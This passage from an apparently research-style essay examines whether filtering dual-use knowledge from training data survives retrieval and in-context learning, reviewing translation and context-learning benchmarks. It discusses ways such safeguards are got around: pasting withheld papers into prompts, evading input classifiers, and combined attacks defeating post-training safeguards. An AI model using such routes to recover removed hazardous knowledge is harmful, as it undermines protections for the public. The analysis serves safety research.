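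Using a passage is harder than the open-book results suggest. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) reports that strong models, including GPT-5, often fail even when the retrieved text contains the answer. They may miss an answer in the middle of a long text, be distracted by irrelevant passages, or rely on what they learned in training instead of the text. A filtered model should be less prone to the last mistake because it has learned less about the removed subject, but it may be worse at telling which passages are irrelevant.

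Larger models tend to be better at using the text they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) compared models of different sizes and separated the questions each model could already answer from those it couldn't. It found that smaller models were held back mainly by failing to use retrieved passages. O'Brien and colleagues' models had less trouble, but their questions were designed to be easy to answer with the abstract, which was short and always the right one.

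Finding the text also seems to depend on a model's ability. In *SAGE* (2026), which tested research agents with web search, GPT-5 was the most accurate on questions with short answers. The number of searches didn't explain the differences in accuracy. The stronger models appeared to do better because they divided questions into more useful searches and chose evidence more carefully. In *DeepSearchQA* (2026), whose tasks require several steps of searching and reasoning, OpenAI's research agents o3 Deep Research and the smaller o4 Mini Deep Research got 44% and 40% of the tasks fully right. Smaller reasoning models scored much lower.

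These results suggest that as models improve, they get better at finding filtered information with a search tool, so filtering can become less effective even if models don't reconstruct anything. But the comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size, since the models also differ in their training. None of them compares a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so they can't show whether a filtered model would search as well as an unfiltered model of the same general ability.

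A filtered model may search poorly for the missing text, because dividing a question into good searches takes some knowledge of the subject. If a filter has removed every page about gallium, the model may fail to search for the metal when a question calls for it.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) offers an indirect comparison by giving the same models two versions of the same tasks. One version uses documents about real people, places and things, and the other uses documents with the same structure but invented names. The facts and reasoning correspond, so the versions differ mainly in whether the model can draw on what it learned in training. Without access to the documents, the models scored about 20 on questions that require several facts when the names were real, and close to zero when they were invented.

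Letting the models retrieve documents improved their scores on both versions, but more on the one with real names, so access to the text didn't make up for the missing knowledge. The models were also better at navigating to a target page with real names, especially in the harder cases. A filtered model with a search tool may likewise lag behind an unfiltered one on tasks that take several steps, even if it does almost as well when given a single abstract.

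The comparison could overstate that disadvantage, because a model given real names can sometimes remember the answer instead of reasoning from the documents. It could also understate it, because a model that reads about an invented city still knows what a city is, while a filtered model may lack the removed subject's basic concepts as well as its names. Whether a long textbook could teach it those concepts is a harder question than whether it can look up a fact.

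The multi-step tasks are also where a person has most to gain from the model. O'Brien and colleagues observed in August 2025 that users could search for the information themselves. This is convincing for a single fact, which they can look up in minutes, but much less so if the model finds the relevant papers, compares them and drafts a plan. It is also less convincing for models that can work on a problem for hours, as OpenAI's did on the gluon proof.

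### Hosted and open-weight models

Much also depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users only send it prompts. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could take advantage of the open-book result by filtering dual-use biology out of the training data and keeping it in a separate library. Everyone would use the same model, but it could search the library only for trusted researchers. This is simpler than training two models, and the provider could withdraw somebody's access without retraining.

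A restricted library withholds only knowledge that people can't get elsewhere. If a paper is freely available, an untrusted user can paste it into the prompt, or the model may find it with an ordinary web search. The provider would have to control uploads and search results too. The results with invented names suggest that trusted researchers may also get a worse tool than an unfiltered model. Roland and colleagues' detachable modules avoid this problem by keeping knowledge of the sensitive subject in the weights, but require a different training method.

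Filtering can make misuse of a hosted model easier to notice. A model that has learned a hazardous fact can state it in response to a short, vague question. A filtered model may need the missing text in its prompt, and the provider can inspect both the prompt and any reasoning the model writes. Rathi and Radford note that providers who keep their weights private can run classifiers on a model's inputs, outputs and internal activity.

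Shumailov and colleagues likewise conclude that removing knowledge isn't enough and that developers also need to screen prompts and answers. But they expect screening to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and it isn't always clear what a model could infer from a harmless fact in the prompt. A prompt can describe a big striped cat, for example, without using any forbidden word. Refusing a request can also backfire by revealing to the user which piece of knowledge matters.

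A classifier that screens prompts may also miss the same documents as a similar classifier used to filter the training data, such as the price list with gallium's density. Screening also produces false alarms, because a vaccine researcher may paste in the same abstract as someone with bad intentions. Rathi and Radford, as well as O'Brien and colleagues, warn that determined users can get around such classifiers. Being able to see prompts therefore gives a provider a better chance of catching misuse but doesn't guarantee it.

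None of this applies to an open-weight model. When someone runs the model on their own computer, its developer can't see the prompts or the model's written reasoning, or control which library the person connects to it. The developer can still decline to publish a collection they have assembled themselves. Open models can also be good search agents. In *SAGE*, the open agent DR Tulu beat Google's Gemini 2.5 agents on questions with short answers.

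Safeguards added after training can make a filtered model worse at using hazardous text in its prompt, but none that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood a combination of attacks. For an open-weight model, the remaining reassurance is that a user who has the text may not need the model, but this becomes less reassuring as models get better at using the text they are given.

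## Learning a new subject from long reference material

The filtered biology models could answer a question when the abstract in their prompt contained the answer. Someone working in a removed subject would need more, because they would face problems that the reference material doesn't solve directly. They could paste a whole textbook into the prompt and hope the model learns the subject well enough to apply it. If this kind of in-context learning worked well, filtering would hinder only users who couldn't get a good textbook.

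The closest experiments test ordinary, unfiltered models on subjects that are new to them, such as a language with almost no written record or the laws of an invented country.

### One grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. Ruder explains in *True Zero-shot MT* that it suits such a test because it is almost absent from pretraining data, has no close relative with many speakers and uses the Latin alphabet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a Kalamang benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). The model translates new sentences using a linguist's grammar of more than 500 pages, a Kalamang-English word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentence pairs.

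The usual score is chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale up to 100. A model with no knowledge of Kalamang still scores above zero, presumably because it copies names and matches some common letter sequences by chance.

The book was too long for most models in 2023, so the benchmark came with extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. The best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and a human linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. In 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window (the most text a model can take in at once) held a million tokens. It read the entire grammar and scored 59.1. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, and they also ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Meta's *Llama 4* page gives results for the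 company's Scout model and the larger Maverick.

| Translator | Material | chrF into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2023 | What fitted in the prompt | 45.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole book | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sentence pairs | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar and sentence pairs | 58.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Half the book | 42.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Whole book | 39.7 |
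| Llama 4 Maverick | Half the book | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Whole book | 50.8 |
| Human linguist | Same kind of material | 57.0 |

Google's *Our next-generation model* reported that Gemini translated about as well as a person who learned from the same content. That holds for translation into Kalamang, but the person was clearly better at translating from it. Computer Weekly quotes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, citing ratings of 4.36 out of 6 for Gemini and 5.52 for the human learner.

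Neither comparison is very reliable. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that each test set had only 50 sentences, all short and easy, and that the person could learn from the test sentences while working through them. This person, who wasn't fluent in Kalamang, also rated both the model's translations and their own.

### Explanations and examples

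A grammar book explains the rules of a language in prose and illustrates them with sentences and their translations. Aycock and colleagues separated these two parts by hand and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used chrF++, a stricter version of chrF that also accounts for word order, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

| In the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
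|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples chosen to match each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples account for most of the gain, though they make up less than a fifth of the book. For translation into English, adding the explanations to the examples didn't help. For translation into Kalamang, the explanations alone did worse than a plain word list. Adding them to the examples seemed to raise the score by 3.6 points, but the whole book's lead over the examples shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers tidied the examples and kept the word-by-word notes that linguists put under them. Across all the prompts they tried, the score closely followed the share of the test sentences' words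 that appeared in the prompt.

Aycock and colleagues also trained a small, 1.3-billion-parameter translation model on the book's example sentences alone. Training took an hour on one graphics processor, and the model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Because the small model did this without any explanations, the task is a poor test of whether models learn from them. In Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini could already translate to some extent, explanations alone lowered its scores.

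Gemini could use grammatical information when its form and the task were suitable. The researchers replaced the book's prose with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, and asked the model to tell an original Kalamang sentence from a version with its words scrambled. Gemini scored slightly higher with the list and the examples than with the examples alone, by up to 3 percentage points. The list was not much shorter than the prose it replaced, so the form of the book's explanations may have been part of the problem.

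This pattern may not carry over to subjects in which reasoning matters more, because translating short sentences mostly requires finding the right words. If it did carry over, a textbook's worked examples would help a filtered model more than its chapters of theory. That wouldn't reassure a developer much, since practical manuals are full of examples.

### A harder language and an invented one

Shaw and colleagues tested whether the Kalamang scores depended on easy sentences. They chose Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar of more than 300,000 tokens and wrote realistic test sentences on topics such as vendors' prices and medical research. GPT-4.1 also had a dictionary. On the first of their two test sets, it scored 13.6 without any material, 17.7 with the full grammar, and 19.2 with only the grammar's example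 sentences. Even on simple sentences from a language course, it scored only 33.

One back-translation shows what such a score can mean. The original English sentence advised keeping away from a person who shouts in a public place. GPT-4.1 translated it into Kanuri, and a native speaker translated the result back into English as a sentence about keeping informed somebody who investigates where meetings take place.

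A linguist who knew no Kanuri translated 102 of the sentences with the same books and scored 19.3. Shaw and colleagues also had people compare the translations with those of native speakers, on a scale where 100 means the judges couldn't tell which was better. For meaning, the linguist scored 27 and GPT-4.1 with the example sentences scored 29. For natural wording, they scored 12 and 15. The differences between the two are within the margin of error, and both scored far below a native speaker. Much of the shortfall was probably due to the books, which didn't contain enough for even a better reader to write good Kanuri.

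When a model mistranslates a natural language, it may have misread a rule, or the book may have omitted it. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) removed this doubt in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* by inventing pairs of languages. Each prompt contained a complete set of formal rules and a sentence to translate, with no example translations. Some rules set the word order, such as a verb before its object in one language and after it in the other, and the rest paired invented words. The rules determined the translation of every sentence, and a model got credit only for an exact match.

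GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were almost perfect with small grammars and short sentences. This is good evidence against the view that models can't use a description of a language without examples. It only partly answers Aycock and colleagues, because a chapter of linguistic prose requires a lot of interpretation that formal rules don't. Petty and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules and words that a human language needs. It also fell noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order did not affect accuracy. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the right vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and dropping a word. The models apparently interpreted the purpose of the rules correctly but failed to identify which one applied.

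### Invented laws and product manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test from languages to many subjects. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, has 500 texts and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the texts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, made others by altering real documents, and took the rest from very new or obscure sources. The tasks include deciding a case under the fictional law, troubleshooting a product from its manual, and working out a physical law from a table of measurements. The prompts average about 10,000 tokens and always contain the information needed for the task.

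Without the texts, a model solved under 1% of the tasks, so hardly any success came from prior knowledge. With them, the ten models solved 17.2% on average. For five of the ten, the table shows the share of failed answers in which the model ignored something in the text, misused it, or did both.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures that ignored the text | Failures that misused it |
|---|---|---|---|
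| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% |

These models date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so 23.7% is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

The scores also understate how well the models learned. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks for each task, and a single "no" counts as failure. If a model passed each check independently with probability p, it would solve a typical task with probability p^16.6, so it would need to pass only about 92% of the checks to solve 23.7% of the tasks, and about 89% to solve 13.2%. The true pass rates are probably lower, because failures probably cluster in the harder tasks. Even so, a model that fails most tasks may have learned most of what each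 one required. A mostly right answer may still be useful for a task such as deciding a legal case, but it may be worthless for a procedure in which every step matters.

In one example, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the manual had no such command, but its plan left out the mandatory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. Its response passed two of the four checks.

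A re-analysis of the benchmark confirms that missing information was rarely the cause. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or the text, and 71.6% to an explicit statement. Only 0.4% couldn't be derived from the text, and the rest came from snippets too short to judge. The paper also tested twelve methods for helping models use the texts, but they did little better than putting everything in the prompt.

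Models did better at applying stated rules than at finding unstated ones. All of them solved more than 29% of the tasks that required looking up and applying legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. On tasks that required working out a pattern from data or acting in a simulated environment, the ten models averaged 11.8%. This matters for reconstruction because a user whose textbook does not cover the removed knowledge needs the model to infer what the text does not state.

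Models also struggle when the material includes images. On *CLBench-V*, a 2026 benchmark that combines text with images, the best of six recent models scored 0.2847 overall. The benchmark's tasks and scoring differ from those of CL-bench, so this score can't show whether models have improved since then.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Pasting text into a prompt could help a filtered model even when the text contains nothing new to it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same facts. They then used a cloze test to test the model on conclusions that followed from those facts.

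Putting the facts in the prompt and fine-tuning on them differed most when the model had to reverse a statement. The training facts described invented celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description, and the model was tested on giving the name from the description. For others, the facts came in both orders. With all the facts in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, because it tended to give names that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence.

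Prompting also did much better on syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. It had less of an advantage in a larger test with 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. It also did better in a preliminary test of an invented mathematical procedure, particularly when the model saw few examples.

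A filtered model is still trained on adjacent data, but Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can often fail to draw a simple conclusion from facts stored in its weights. A user who pastes the same permitted articles into the prompt might therefore get a removed fact that the model can't produce closed-book. Closed-book tests would miss this kind of reconstruction, and so would an open-book test whose text states the answer. However, as with the planted-hint experiments, fine-tuning may understate what models can infer from pretraining data, so putting the articles in the prompt may help less with facts a model learned in pretraining.

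In the experiment with the unnamed city, by contrast, GPT-3.5 located the city better after training on the distances than with 200 of them in its prompt. This could be because locating the city means averaging out errors across many numbers, which gradual training does well. Reversing a statement or joining two of them takes one or two exact steps, which a model can do more easily when the statements are in its prompt. GPT-3.5 was also an older model and probably worse at using a long prompt.

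One part of the test with nonsense words is especially similar to the case of a filtered subject. For some categories, the model learned only which larger category they belonged to and had to infer everything else, as if a chemistry text said only that gallium is a metal. Putting the facts in the prompt barely helped here. The model has to find what is true of the larger category and apply it to the smaller one, and nothing in the question points to the sentences it needs.

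Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals in this test, unlike in the one with celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped, since a model that has learned that birds include eagles, and that eagles have wings, has a second way to infer that an eagle is a kind of bird. Plenty of closely related training data could similarly give a filtered model extra ways to infer what was removed.

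Learning from a prompt and learning through fine-tuning can be combined. The researchers had a model write out conclusions from the facts in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than prompting alone, and it no longer needed the documents. People who can train a model could in principle do this with a textbook, so an open-weight model might learn more from the book than a single prompt allows.

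### What holds a reader back

The text first has to fit in the model's context window, and context windows have grown quickly. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page gives no Kalamang scores for Llama 3.1 405B, only its window size of 128,000 tokens. Llama 4 Maverick's window holds a million tokens and Scout's holds ten million. If a book like the Kanuri grammar takes 300,000 tokens, Maverick can fit about three such books and Scout about 33. The window's length depends on a model's design and training, so a larger model doesn't automatically have a longer one.

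An entire research literature is still too large for a model's context window. The forget collection that O'Brien and colleagues drew on has 24,453 papers. If each had 8,000 tokens, a modest guess, they would total nearly 200 million tokens, or 20 times Scout's window. A model would have to search such a collection, which brings its own difficulties.

A model may use a text poorly even when all of it fits in the prompt. Both Llama 4 models were worse at translating into Kalamang with the whole book than with half of it. Gemini did better with 800 well-chosen words of examples than with the whole grammar. In CL-bench, every model solved fewer tasks as the prompt grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest prompts. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents in their largest sets because extra documents interfered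 with its answers. A user can help a lot by including only the chapter that matters, but choosing it takes some knowledge of the subject.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. If a model has a 98% chance of translating each word correctly, and errors are independent, it gets a 20-word sentence entirely right 67% of the time and a 50-word sentence 36% of the time. At 99% per word, these rates rise to 82% and 61%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and a test that scores only complete successes may show little progress before that point. Models that check their own work may do better than this arithmetic suggests. In CL-bench, however, more written reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and it helped GPT-5.2 little or even hurt it on some kinds of task.

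Some of what an expert knows isn't in any book. A goat's cheese recipe can give the number of weeks in the cellar, but a beginner may not learn from it how firm the curd should feel before cutting. The Kanuri translations may be a similar case. They conveyed the meaning more often than they sounded natural, and it is hard to write rules for what sounds natural. The entropy floor here applies to the prompt as well as the training data, so a larger model can't supply what both leave out. Notes and messages sometimes record such knowledge, though in a disorganised form. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion benchmark of 405 tasks that uses everyday conversations and fragmented notes instead of tidy manuals.

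The evidence on size is limited. Maverick beat Scout by about 11 to 12 points when translating into Kalamang and 10 when translating into English. Both use 17 billion parameters for each token, but Maverick has 128 groups of parameters to draw them from and Scout has 16, so Maverick can store much more. The two may also differ in training, and Meta reported the figures itself. Developers don't publish the sizes of most models tested on CL-bench, where the newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1.

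In CL-bench, stronger models seem to notice more of what they read, but their advantage in applying it correctly is smaller. Multiplying the failure rates by the shares in the table shows that GPT-5.1 ignored part of the text in about 42% of all tasks and misused it in about 47%, compared with about 57% and 52% for DeepSeek V3.2. Ten scores taken at one time aren't enough to safely project this pattern onto later models.

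### Readers without the background

The models in all these tests lacked the new material but had the background to understand it. The Kalamang grammar is in English, and Gemini had already learned what verbs and suffixes are. A model given the laws of a fictional country has already learned what courts and contracts are for. A narrow filter would leave a model in much the same position. If the filter removed only the pages that mention gallium, the model could still draw on a good knowledge of metals, density and the periodic table when given a chapter on gallium.

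A broader filter might also remove the background knowledge, and some evidence suggests this would make a supplied text less useful. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models misused medical words even when a question contained them. Talkie, whose training text predates computers, could write only trivial Python programs from the examples in its prompt. But these models were all weak by current standards, and a larger model might have done better with the same gaps.

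In Petty and colleagues' tests with invented languages, GPT-5 translated best when the target language used the Latin alphabet, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. When the Hebrew script included vowel marks, it never got a sentence right, although the prompt contained every word it needed. The grammars were of the same kind in each case, so unfamiliar writing was enough to prevent the model from using rules it could otherwise follow. However, an unfamiliar script is different from a missing concept. A score of zero even on three-word sentences suggests that GPT-5 had trouble producing the marks, and the exact-match test counts a translation with any error as wrong.

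Lampinen and colleagues' results with nonsense words, however, show that a model doesn't always need to know a subject's vocabulary to reason about it. The model had never seen "glon" or "troff" but could still reason about them, because the test required little beyond knowing what "all" means and what it is for one category to contain another. Prompting had a smaller advantage for reversals with nonsense words than for those with invented celebrities, and the researchers think the strange words may have interfered with the model's reasoning over a long text.

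Removing the background may also delay a user more than it stops them, because general textbooks are easy to find. If a model was trained without the periodic table, a user could paste an introduction to chemistry into the prompt before the chapter on gallium. The entropy floor given earlier, H(Y) − I(Y; S, P), depends on the permitted training text S and the prompt P jointly, so moving an introduction from S to P doesn't change it. The model then has to learn both the background and the new material from one long prompt, and current models lose accuracy on long prompts like this. Removing the background therefore gives a developer some protection, but it makes the model worse at chemistry for everybody.

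It is still unclear how much protection a broad filter adds by removing background material, but researchers could test this. They could train models of several sizes with a narrow filter, a broad filter and no filter, then give each one a textbook on the removed subject and problems that the book doesn't solve. A second version of the prompt would add an introductory textbook. If the broadly filtered models did as well as the narrowly filtered ones with the introductory textbook, removing the background material would only have made the user supply a longer prompt. If only the larger ones did as well, the extra protection from broad filters would disappear as models grew.
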